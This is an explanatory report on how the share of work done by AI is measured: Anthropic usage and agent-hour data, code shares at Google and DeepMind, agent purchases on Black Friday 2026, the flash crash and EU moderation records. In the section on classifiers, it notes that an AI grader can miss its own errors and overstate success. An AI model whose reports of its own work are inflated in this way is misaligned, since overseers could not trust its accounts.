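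About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same work. A typical chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. The remaining third came from the different mix of products.

Better models don't seem to be the main explanation either. Claude Code users choose Anthropic's most capable models far more often, but among sessions that ran on the mid-range Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. This fits the idea that aggregate competence depends on tools as well as models, and that a company could get people to delegate more work by changing the product around a model without changing the model. However, users weren't assigned to products at random, and people who already want to hand over a whole job may choose Claude Code for that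 reason.

The size of the gap is also hard to judge. It is less than a tenth of the distance from 1 to 5, and averaging the scores assumes that a step from 2 to 3 adds as much autonomy as a step from 4 to 5.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. On average, Claude took around 10 actions per user prompt.

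Users delegated the most work when they knew the subject well. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions, compared with about 5 for a novice's. Claude's output in these sessions therefore depends partly on human expertise, and would probably shrink if the experts left. In Critch's production web, AI systems also make the planning decisions. A single automation share would not show how far Claude Code is from that scenario, because it would count a session as handed over whether the user had planned the work carefully or given Claude a vague goal.

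### Observed exposure and success-weighted coverage

Sessions are hard to compare with jobs, so in March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory at Anthropic converted them into a score for each occupation. Their measure, observed exposure, starts from the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues judged feasible. A task counts as covered if enough work-related use of Claude matches it. Automated use gets full weight and augmented use half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

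Anthropic's January 2026 report has a related measure called effective AI coverage. It multiplies each covered task's share of working time by Claude's success rate on it and adds up the results. The table shows both measures for the letting coordinator whose job illustrated exposure scores earlier. The usage and success figures are invented.

| Task | Share of hours | Recorded use | Observed exposure | Success rate | Effective coverage |
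|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write adverts for vacant flats | 10% | Augmented | 5% | 80% | 8% |
| Answer tenants' questions | 20% | Automated | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Show flats to applicants | 60% | None | 0% | | 0% |
| Translate notices | 5% | Automated | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Copy details from references | 5% | None | 0% | | 0% |
| Whole job | 100% | | 30% | | 24.5% |

Claude appears in three of the five tasks, so simple task coverage is 60%. Weighting the tasks by time cuts coverage by more than a third, even before discounting augmented use, and the two measures are at half that level or lower.

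An occupation's effective coverage can be higher or lower than the share of its tasks that appear in Claude's records. Only two of the nine tasks of data entry workers appear, but one of them, reading source documents and entering the data, takes up most of their time and has a high success rate, so their effective coverage is among the highest of any occupation. Claude covers half of a microbiologist's tasks but not the laboratory research that takes the most time.

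Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, but this doesn't mean that AI does three quarters of programming. A task passes the threshold once enough matching use appears in the records, whether that use comes from a few programmers or nearly all of them. Observed exposure therefore replaces u with something close to a yes or no, which inflates it as an estimate of how much work AI does, while leaving out every other company's AI lowers it. The size of each error is unknown, so we can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low overall.

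At the other end, 30% of US workers have an observed exposure of zero. They include cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, whose tasks appear too rarely in records of Claude use to be counted.

### What users say AI can do

For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic also surveyed Claude users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to samples of their sessions. The survey asked users to choose one of five bands for the share of their work tasks that AI could do entirely on its own today, which Anthropic calls reported exposure. Occupations with higher observed exposure also had higher reported exposure. The reported figures were consistently higher than the observed ones but lower than the theoretical scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

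Part of the gap exists because one measure covers what people believe AI could do and the other covers what they use it for. Someone can believe that AI could write all their reports and still write them themselves. Some of the difference may reflect diffusion lag, the delay between AI becoming able to do a task and people widely using it. Anthropic adds that not every worker does every task listed for their occupation, and that the survey's respondents use AI more than most people.

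The sample is far from typical. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of US employment, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions.

Even so, the question is useful because it covers what AI can do without a person, which the usual exposure labels don't measure. Workers with at least 15 years in their field put the share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. Experienced workers may know about parts of the job that beginners overlook, or beginners may do simpler work. People with a higher automation share also reported higher exposure. They may have learned what AI can do by handing it whole tasks, or they may have handed over tasks because they already trusted it.

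### How other companies' records compare

OpenAI's data shows a much less technical pattern of use. A September 2025 study by OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with ChatGPT. More than 70% of queries were unrelated to work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. In early 2026, OpenAI reported that the balance between work and other uses was still following past trends.

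The latest release, OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (October 2026), sorts consumers' work requests from nearly 100 countries into 165 activities. Making decisions was the largest category in the US, at 21.6% of work requests, according to Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026). Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7%.

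The 21.6% figure shows what people want help with, but not how many decisions AI makes. If a manager asks ChatGPT to compare two suppliers and then picks one, the manager has made the decision, so the request is AI-assisted activity.

Computer and mathematical tasks, by comparison, made up 35% of Claude chats in February 2026. The two companies use different categories, and the Claude figure includes personal use, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But the difference is large enough to show that one provider's customers don't represent the whole economy. Anthropic's API data also excludes traffic that isn't routed directly through Anthropic.

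OpenAI's technical users may also have moved to another product. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and growth was fastest outside software development. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Each week, more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once.

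Codex accounts for a much larger share of output tokens (the small units in which models generate text) than of users. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a blog post about the study of the same title, Vaughan (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex in a 28-day period ending in June, but that it produced 16.5% of the output tokens for individual accounts across Codex and ChatGPT. In organisations, 17.3% of users had used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the tokens.

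Neither count measures how much work was completed. An agent that rewrites the same file six times produces more tokens than one that gets it right the first time. Virtualization Review (2026) points out that output tokens are not the same as completed work or economic value.

Another complication is that people use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, as OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) found. Among about 6,200 US workers, such tasks grew from 13.1% of their AI work in April 2026 to 25.9% in July, according to *OpenAI研究：AI正推动员工承担更多跨职业任务* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. If a marketing manager uses AI to write a program, a method that assigns each task to the occupation that usually does it adds the program to the programmers' score, even though it may be a program that no programmer would have written.

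*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of 200,000 conversations with the Bing Copilot chatbot, recorded the user's goal separately from the AI's action. For example, someone who asks how to print a document wants to operate office equipment, and the chatbot teaches them how. A measure based only on users' goals would count this as AI operating the printer. The conversations date from 2024, so they largely predate the agents that now carry out such tasks themselves.

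### AI judging AI

All these large studies use AI models to classify conversations, because there are too many for people to read. Anthropic checked its January 2026 classifiers against a human researcher's judgements on a small set of chats that users had submitted as feedback. It kept the classifiers it considered "directionally accurate" and warns against treating any of the measures as exact.

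Some labels can be checked against automatic logs, which recorded code changes in more than 90% of the Claude Code sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code. Success is harder to confirm. Among users with at least intermediate expertise, the classifier rated 91% to 92% of Claude Code sessions as at least partly successful. Only 28% to 33% met a stricter test that also required hard evidence, such as passing software tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Effective AI coverage uses success rates as an input, so changing the definition of success could raise or lower it severalfold.

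A Claude model classifying transcripts may also miss errors that it would make itself. If Claude misunderstands a tax rule while filling in a form, for example, the classifier may misunderstand the rule too and record a success. Users who notice the error can say so, and the classifier can take their complaint into account, but it won't have that information when nobody reads the output.

### Work without a conversation

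The Economic Index began as a study of chats between one person and one model. By June 2026, long-running agent tasks were a growing part of Claude's use, and Anthropic acknowledged that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI". Its study of Claude Code decisions excluded sessions with no person taking part, although these were a substantial share of activity.

The API samples do include such work, but in fragments. Two kinds of API workflow at least doubled their share between November 2025 and February 2026. One was sales outreach, including finding potential customers and drafting emails to them. The other was trading and market operations, in which Claude monitors markets and proposes investments. AI could run either workflow from start to finish, or a person could approve every email and trade. A single prompt and response usually won't contain enough information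 to tell which is happening.

Anthropic expects the problem to grow as AI systems interact with one another, perhaps in ways that simple classifiers can't interpret. Trade between automated companies, as in Critch's story, would also split the records between providers. If a buyer's agent runs on Claude and the seller's agent runs on a GPT model, Anthropic and OpenAI each have a record of one side of the negotiation, and neither may know whether the goods arrived.

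## What does it mean when AI does most of the work inside a company?

AI providers' records usually end when the model replies. An employer can follow the work further because its systems show which output staff kept and what they did in the meantime. Several technology companies have published such figures, most often the share of their new code that AI writes.

### How to count AI's share of code

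AI's share of a company's code depends on the stage at which someone measures it. First, an AI tool suggests code, and the programmer keeps or rejects it. The programmer or an agent then saves a batch of edits as a commit. One or more commits go to a colleague for review as a proposed change, and if the reviewer approves, the company merges the change into its main code.

Suppose a team's programmers type 100,000 characters in a month while AI tools generate 900,000. At 40 characters a line, the programmers write 2,500 lines and the AI writes 22,500. The programmers keep 7,500 of the AI's lines. The table adds invented figures for the later stages.

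| What the team counts | AI | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters produced | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 90% |
| Lines kept | 7,500 | 10,000 | 75% |
| Commits containing any AI-written code | 95 | 100 | 95% |
| Commits made by an agent | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Merged changes with no human edits | 8 | 40 | 20% |

The team could truthfully put AI's share at 95% or at 20%. Only the last row comes close to measuring AI-run activity, and even its figure is too high if a person approved each of those eight changes.

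Counting lines also overstates the AI's share when its code is wordier than a person's. If the AI writes three lines where a person would write one, its 7,500 lines accomplish only as much as the 2,500 that people wrote, so its share is 50% instead of 75%.

### What companies report

Google's figure is the best known. According to The Decoder, AI generated 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, and human developers review it. Google hasn't explained whether it counts lines, commits or merged changes, so nobody outside the company can tell which row of the table the 75% belongs to. The threefold rise is still informative if Google used the same method each time. The figure covers only new code, so most of the software that Google runs could still be human-written.

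Other companies count differently. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI generated 20% to 30% of the code in some projects. In late 2025, Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups. An agent that fixes one line of a long change has assisted with it, so this target resembles the 95% row more than the 75% row.

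Targets for AI use also make AI's share of the work weaker evidence of its competence. Programmers can meet a target by using AI where it doesn't help, which is a small case of the proxy problem that Christiano describes.

Public code provides evidence that coding agents are spreading well beyond AI laboratories. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, the share of projects that show coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and mid-2026, according to Anthropic. This figure doesn't measure AI's share of the code, because a project counts whether an agent wrote one file or all of them.

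### Agent hours at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of a single company. It combines hiring records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys and calendars with 17 interviews. It reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked.

*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, explains the calculation. Agent hours cover only sessions that an employee started, including any sub-agents those sessions launched. They include time spent generating text and using tools but exclude waits of more than 30 minutes. Employee hours are the number of staff multiplied by 40 hours a week.

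Agents working in parallel each add their hours to the total. 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) gives the example of three agents adding three hours by working for one, and warns that six times the hours doesn't mean six times the output. With a 40-hour working week, a ratio of 6 to 1 comes to 240 agent hours per employee per week, which is six agents running throughout working hours or between one and two running day and night. In Anthropic's research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1.

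Like output tokens, agent hours go up when an agent keeps retrying a failed step. They also go down when a faster model does the same job. The ratio can therefore move in the opposite direction from AI competence.

Waiting may also inflate the ratio. According to 박정환, about 80% of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, instead gives 80% as the share of delays that come from waiting for a person. But Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also reports that the agents spent more time waiting for people than working. The 30-minute rule seems to allow shorter waits to count as agent hours. If every wait were counted, agents would have been active for only 1.2 hours per employee hour.

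Press accounts disagree about when agents first overtook the staff. 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* gives March 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relies on an article in the Guardian, gives May. The March date is for agents that employees direct and agents that run autonomously, combined. Including autonomous agents can only make the date earlier, so probably all agents combined overtook the staff in March, and the agents that employees direct did so on their own in May.

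The 6 to 1 ratio leaves out the autonomous agents. They are closer to AI-run activity than the interactive sessions, in which a person gives instructions.

### Did more agent hours mean more work?

Output per person rose a great deal. 박정환 reports that commits per engineer reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Wilmers and colleagues also found that sales staff closed more deals and that the company processed more contracts per person. However, Anthropic tripled in size within a year and its revenue rose sharply. When demand for a product is high, each salesperson closes more deals with or without AI.

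To isolate the effect of agents, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted them with 74 who did not. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The researchers measured how much each adopter's output changed after that month, then subtracted the change over the same period among people who had not adopted. If an adopter went from 1,000 to 3,000 lines of code a month while a non-adopter went from 1,000 to 1,200, the estimated effect would be 1,800 lines, because 200 of the extra 2,000 would probably have come anyway.

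The amount of code engineers added rose sharply after they started using agents. The method controls for lasting differences between engineers, such as talent, and for anything that affects everyone in a given month, such as a product launch. It can't control for the reasons an engineer started using agents at a particular time. For example, an engineer who moves from planning a project to building it may start using agents that month, but would have written more code anyway. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of adoption was not random.

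More code could also mean worse code. To test this, researchers compared agent-written and human-written code that the same person had committed in the same month to the same folder of related files. They found no difference in how often people deleted the code or reversed the change. This is better evidence of competence than the number of commits because it measures whether the work lasted.

Reversal rates are still an indirect measure of reliability. Programmers choose which tasks to give agents. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, an earlier study of its own engineers, Anthropic (2025) found that they tended to delegate tasks that were easy to check or where quality mattered less. If agents get the easier tasks, equal reversal rates would mean that agents are somewhat less reliable than people. The comparison of deletions also stops after 90 days, and people can only reverse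 faults they notice.

When failure rates are equal, more output also means more failures in total. If people reverse 2% of commits, a team that makes 100 commits has two reversals to deal with, and a team that makes 510 has about ten.

Some of the additional work would not have been done without AI. In the 2025 study, 132 engineers and researchers estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work, such as building optional dashboards. If a team that used to complete 100 tasks still completes those 100 by hand and uses AI to do 50 more, AI's share of the tasks rises from zero to a third without replacing any human work. A rising AI share is evidence of displaced human work only if the amount of human work falls or grows more slowly than it otherwise would have.

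According to Bot Mutiny, outside researchers whom the Guardian interviewed questioned the motives and framing of the 2026 study. Anthropic sells the agents in the study, and the Guardian expected it to list on the stock market as early as November. The company released aggregated figures without the raw data, so outsiders can't reproduce them. A commercial motive doesn't make the figures wrong, and the finding about waiting does little to promote the agents. But agent hours can be defined in many ways, and a company about to sell shares has a reason to prefer a definition that gives a large number.

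### Human attention as the bottleneck

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce. They estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, assuming 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department.

| Department | Reading time per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
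|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

Engineers who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through about 9% of the output. They don't need to read all of it, since much of it is intermediate work that an agent later replaces, and automatic tests can catch some errors. There is a separate dispute over whether people who approve work they have mostly not read are really supervising it.

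Employees have responded by spending more effort managing agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". It includes writing instructions for groups of agents, building dashboards to monitor them and having one agent review another. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% in a year, and Hochstein reports 29% for the infrastructure team. The 22% is a share of chats with Claude, based on a classifier that labelled 2,000 one-line chat summaries. Bot Mutiny describes it as a share of employees' time, but chats about managing agents may be longer or shorter than others.

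A simple model shows why agent hours and finished work can come apart:

finished changes = the smaller of (changes that agents can draft) and (hours available for review ÷ review hours per change)

Suppose ten engineers have a combined 100 hours a week for review, and each change takes half an hour to review, so they can approve 200 changes a week. If their agents already draft 300, doubling the agents' hours raises the drafts to 600, but the team still finishes 200. If better tests instead cut the review time to 15 minutes, the team finishes 300 changes with no additional agent hours, because it can now review everything the agents draft.

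Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, describes the same bottleneck in her team, where reviewing and integrating code, rather than writing it, now limits how fast software ships. If attention is the limit, a high ratio of agent hours may mostly reflect a long queue. Hochstein notes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

Human attention evidently limits agents less than it did, though. Engineers still work about the same number of hours, so if commits rise fivefold, they have about a fifth as much time for each one. Some commits are probably smaller than before, but if reversal rates really are no worse, the agents need less human attention for the same work. Finished work per hour of human attention is therefore a better sign of growing competence than agent hours. One Anthropic engineer has already set up an agent to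 sort the requests that other agents send. If such arrangements work well, human attention may limit agents less in future.

### DeepMind's figures on human steering

AI can write most of a company's code without working independently. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, so at most about 12% were AI-run. This fits the 2025 survey at Anthropic, in which engineers used Claude for 59% of their work but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20%.

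DeepMind also found no significant acceleration in its AI progress. Its internal index of model capability kept rising at a steady rate, and DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

Writing code faster can have a small effect on the speed of research because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes 30% of a project's time and the rest goes to running experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 73% as long as before (70% plus 3%). Even if coding were instant, the project would take 70% as long.

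A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two accounts are hard to reconcile completely, though releases can become more frequent without the index rising faster if each new model is a smaller step. AI could also have become essential to keeping up the old rate of progress without increasing it. The October account is at least based on measurements, while "a major factor" could describe almost any contribution.

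### Do AI companies predict the wider economy?

Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the economy because it has rebuilt its work around AI. But Anthropic is an unusual employer. Many of its staff write software, where automatic tests can catch many mistakes, and they know the models well and get new tools early. A hospital or a building firm has few of these advantages.

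Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), not to be confused with Microsoft's study of Bing Copilot of the same title, covers a broader group of employers. It draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around it. If that is typical, a company gets only part of the benefit by buying access to a model, and the time needed to reorganise adds to the diffusion lag.

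Hiring at Anthropic changed in a similar way. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, junior staff fell from 27% of new technical hires to 9%, while the company kept growing. Around a third of its machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Layoffs are therefore a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over, since a growing company can give AI the work that new hires would have done without laying anyone off.

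We can't tell from the 58 companies how common any of this is, because all of them had chosen to use Claude, and people who agree to an interview about AI may have had better experiences with it than those who don't. Some of the use may also reflect pressure from company leaders. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs*, reports that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched.

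National statistics showed little sign of such changes in mid-2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, who worked on both Anthropic studies, wrote in July that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, but this figure is weak evidence about what AI can do in the companies that use it most, because effects on junior hiring at a few thousand technology companies would be hard to see in it.

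Agent hours added up across the whole economy would have the opposite problem, because heavy use by a small group of workers could make the agents' share large. Computer and mathematical occupations employ about 4% of US workers. If all of them reached Anthropic's ratio of 6 agent hours to each human hour and nobody else used agents, agents would work 24 hours for every 100 that people worked, or 19% of the combined total. At the ratio for Anthropic's researchers, 19 to 1, the agents' share would be 43%.

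## How many transactions and decisions does AI carry out?

Unlike agent hours, which measure how long AI systems run, counts of transactions and decisions measure what those systems complete, such as purchases and loan approvals. Transactions and decisions should be easier to count than work inside a company because payment companies and regulators record many of them individually. Deciding which ones to attribute to AI is harder.

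### Four kinds of AI purchase

Suppose someone needs new running shoes. AI can take part in the purchase in four ways:

- **Influenced:** she asks a chatbot how running shoes should fit, then picks a pair herself.
- **Recommended:** the chatbot names a pair and a shop, and she buys it there.
- **Executed on instruction:** she tells an agent to buy that pair in her size, and it fills in the forms and pays.
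- **Initiated within a budget:** she allows an agent to spend $150 a month on sports gear, and it orders the shoes without asking her.

Only the last purchase is clearly AI-run, because she decides on each of the others herself. Some instructions fall in between. If she asks an agent to find and buy any good pair under $150, she decides to buy shoes and the agent decides which pair.

### What agents bought on Black Friday 2026

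Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026, so the weekend from Black Friday to Cyber Monday (27 to 30 November) was its first holiday season. *Black Friday 2026*, a survey of 2,387 US consumers by the payments research and news company PYMNTS, found that 57% of Black Friday buyers used AI for at least some purchases, up from 50% a year earlier. Among those who used AI, 48% said it decided or strongly influenced where they bought, and 40% said the same about what they bought.

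Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate that AI recommendations strongly influenced where about 27% of Black Friday buyers shopped and what about 23% bought. These percentages count people rather than purchases. Shoppers may also misjudge what influenced them, and PYMNTS cautions that the survey can't establish whether a recommendation caused a purchase.

Estimates of the share of spending that AI influences are also high. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) reports that the software company Salesforce projected before the season that AI would drive $75.8 billion of the $357 billion spent globally in the week of Black Friday, or 21%. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-screening company Forter, defines "AI-influenced" sales as including any purchase in which AI played a part.

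Agents placed far fewer orders themselves. Most of the counts come from companies that process payments or check them for fraud. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives figures from the payments company Adyen, the fraud-prevention firm Accertify, and the head of Accenture Song, the marketing business of the consultancy Accenture. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites the New York Times for a figure from the payment processor Stripe. The table adds two more figures, from *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) and *美国黑五消费* (25号观察, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the weekend.

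| Origin of the figure | What it counts | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture Song | US purchases | Under 1% |
| Accertify | Purchases at a sample of online retailers | Well under 1% |
| Adyen | Transactions it processed | Under 0.5% |
| 25号观察 | Online transactions | 0.4% by number, 0.2% by value |
| Stripe | Value of payments | About 0.05% |
| Manic | Orders | 1 in 6,150, or 0.016% |

The Stripe percentage is $20 million in agent orders divided by the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe processed over the same weekend in 2025. If Stripe's total grew in 2026, the true share is lower.

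All six figures are below 1%, but the 0.4% is about 25 times the 0.016%. Each company sees only its own customers, and agents may favour some shops or payment methods over others. Forter found that the average agent order was worth $218, compared with $98 for a direct purchase. If agents placed 0.4% of orders at those prices, they would account for about 0.9% of spending, not 0.2%, so at least one of these figures probably describes a different set of shops.

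Forter also found that agents placed 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 peak season, but their share of all orders could still be tiny. If agents had placed one order in a million in 2025, a 197-fold rise in their share would bring it to about one in 5,000. 25号观察 points out that a low starting point, new products and better monitoring can all inflate growth rates.

None of the six figures separates orders that a person approved from orders that an agent initiated within a budget. The share of purchases that AI ran is therefore probably even smaller than the share that agents placed.

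### How merchants detect agents

Some agents buy through a commerce protocol, a standard that connects them directly to the shop's checkout system. Google's agent and ChatGPT's built-in checkout work like this, and the shop knows that the buyer is an agent. Other agents, including Muse and xAI's Grok, use the shop's ordinary web pages as a person would. Unless such an agent identifies itself, the shop has to infer from the browser's behaviour that no person is using it. Visa and the internet company Cloudflare support systems that let an agent sign each request to prove which agent it is.

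Agents have been shifting their orders from protocols to ordinary web pages, where they are harder to detect. Forter found that agents placed 15% of their orders through ordinary web pages in the week of 7 September and 80% in the week of 23 November. Over roughly the same period, total agent orders on its network grew sixteenfold. A shop with the same pattern that counted only protocol orders would have seen about a fourfold rise (16 × 20% ÷ 85%).

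Many merchants can't follow an AI-assisted sale from start to finish. In PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage*, a survey of 60 US merchants, none of those selling through their own site or app could consistently link visits from AI to completed purchases. About half could identify some of the visits, 37% lost track before the purchase, and 12%, only about seven merchants, couldn't tell agents from people at all. But PYMNTS's *How 23% of Merchants Captured Retail’s Next Agentic Commerce Advantage* (2026) reports that 23% of merchants can clearly identify both traffic and purchases that come from AI. The difference may be partly because clearly identifying some purchases is easier than consistently tracing them.

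Shoppers also switch between AI and ordinary shopping. More than half of the people who use AI for research they used to do on Amazon still buy from Amazon, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026). Amazon may have no record that AI chose the product, and the company that runs the chatbot may never learn about the sale.

Shops that block AI agents lower the count further. Shops have long used software to stop automated visitors, such as programs that test stolen cards, and Forter warns that this software also turns away agents acting for real customers. Some retailers object to the agents themselves, and in November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its Comet browser from shopping on Amazon for users. Other companies welcome agents. In September 2026 the e-commerce platform Shopify opened the checkouts of all its eligible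 merchants to agents that use a browser, as PYMNTS's *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (2026) reports.

If retailers with 40% of all orders blocked AI agents completely, and agents placed 1% of orders everywhere else, agents would place 0.6% of all orders. That share would rise to 1% if the retailers lifted the block and agents became as common there, even if no agent had improved. If an agent is blocked at checkout, the shopper may also finish the order by hand, and the shop would then record a human purchase although AI did nearly all the work.

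### Does a small share mean weak agents?

Reluctance to delegate explains some of the low share. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults had used AI for a shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. In Accenture's survey of 25,590 consumers in 16 countries, 74% said they would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, yet only 9% were open to fully autonomous shopping. Because the question compared AI with a friend, the 74% may mostly reflect low confidence in friends' choices.

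Letting AI complete the purchase also saves little effort. 25号观察 argues that online shops have already made payment easy, and that choosing a laptop or hotel is what takes time. A shopper who lets AI do the research and then pays without its help has delegated most of the work. The share of orders placed by agents would not count this research, so it would underestimate what AI can do.

The range of retailers where agents have bought things is better evidence of competence. Accertify found that agents had placed orders at 55% of the retailers in its sample, so they could complete a checkout on many different sites. But one successful order per site would be enough to produce that figure. The most useful statistic would be the share of attempted purchases that agents complete correctly, with the right item, size and address. This share can't be calculated from counts of completed orders because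 they leave out the failures.

Experiments can avoid both shoppers' reluctance to use AI agents and shops' blocking of them. In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude agents bought, sold and negotiated for the company's employees. A trial like this can provide evidence of how well agents bargain and buy once people let them, but not of how much of the economy's trade they handle.

Agents' share of purchases could rise quickly. Accenture Song's chief executive, Ndidi Oteh, told a conference that agents could make around 10% of purchases near Cyber Monday in 2027. That would be at least a tenfold rise in a year. Forter measured a larger rise in 90 days, but much of it came from the launch of Muse, which placed 47% of agent orders over the period, and launches of that size may be rare. If the forecast comes true, changes in trust and in shops' rules may account for more of the rise than improvements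 in the agents.

### Trading software and the flash crash

In financial markets, by contrast, software with very narrow abilities has long carried out a large share of trades. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) noted that high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, was typically estimated at 50% or more of US share-trading volume. In *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, Haynes and Roberts (2015), economists at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), made a more detailed count using records from 2012 to 2014. They found automated trading on at least one side of about 80% of the volume in currency futures.

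Counting trades with software on "at least one side" makes software's share sound larger than it is. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so if software made up a share s of all participants and they paired up at random, software would be on at least one side of 1 − (1 − s)² of trades. A result of 80% then corresponds to an s of about 55%. The same choice between counting trades and counting sides will arise when AI agents buy from AI sellers, and a headline saying that 80% of trades "involve AI" could be accurate even if people still took nearly half of the sides.

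The flash crash of 6 May 2010 showed how little such software might understand. The SEC and the CFTC reconstructed it in a joint report that September. That afternoon, when traders were nervous, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

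High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although most of that volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Prices fell until an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds, after which they began to recover.

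The disruption spread to individual shares as many automated traders withdrew. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest and regained most of the loss within the hour. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, disputed how much of the fall the selling program had caused.

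A person had decided to sell and had chosen the 9% rule, so the program was executing an instruction. It could place orders far faster than any trader, but it couldn't detect that the market had stopped working normally. A large software-run share of transactions therefore shows that software can do one step cheaply, but it may show nothing about the wider judgement that Critch's automated firms would need. The 14 seconds of rapid trading also show that programs can generate a huge number of transactions while almost nothing reaches a new long-term owner.

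### What counts as one decision?

Decisions are harder to count than purchases, which leave payment records. Most decisions leave no standard record, and the same work can count as one decision or thousands, depending on how someone divides it.

Online moderation is one of the few areas with records that directly separate AI-run decisions from AI-assisted ones, because of the EU's Digital Services Act. When an online platform removes a post, hides it or suspends an account, it has to give the user a statement of reasons. All but the smallest platforms must also send a copy to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Each statement records whether software found the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated.

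The database covers only decisions to restrict something. Suppose software checks a million posts, removes 1,000, leaves 998,500 up and refers 500 to human moderators, who remove 250. The platform files a statement for each of the 1,250 removals, 80% of which were fully automated. But if leaving a post up also counts as a decision, software made 99.95% of the decisions. The law also doesn't require statements for deceptive bulk advertising, so the database omits much of the spam that software removes.

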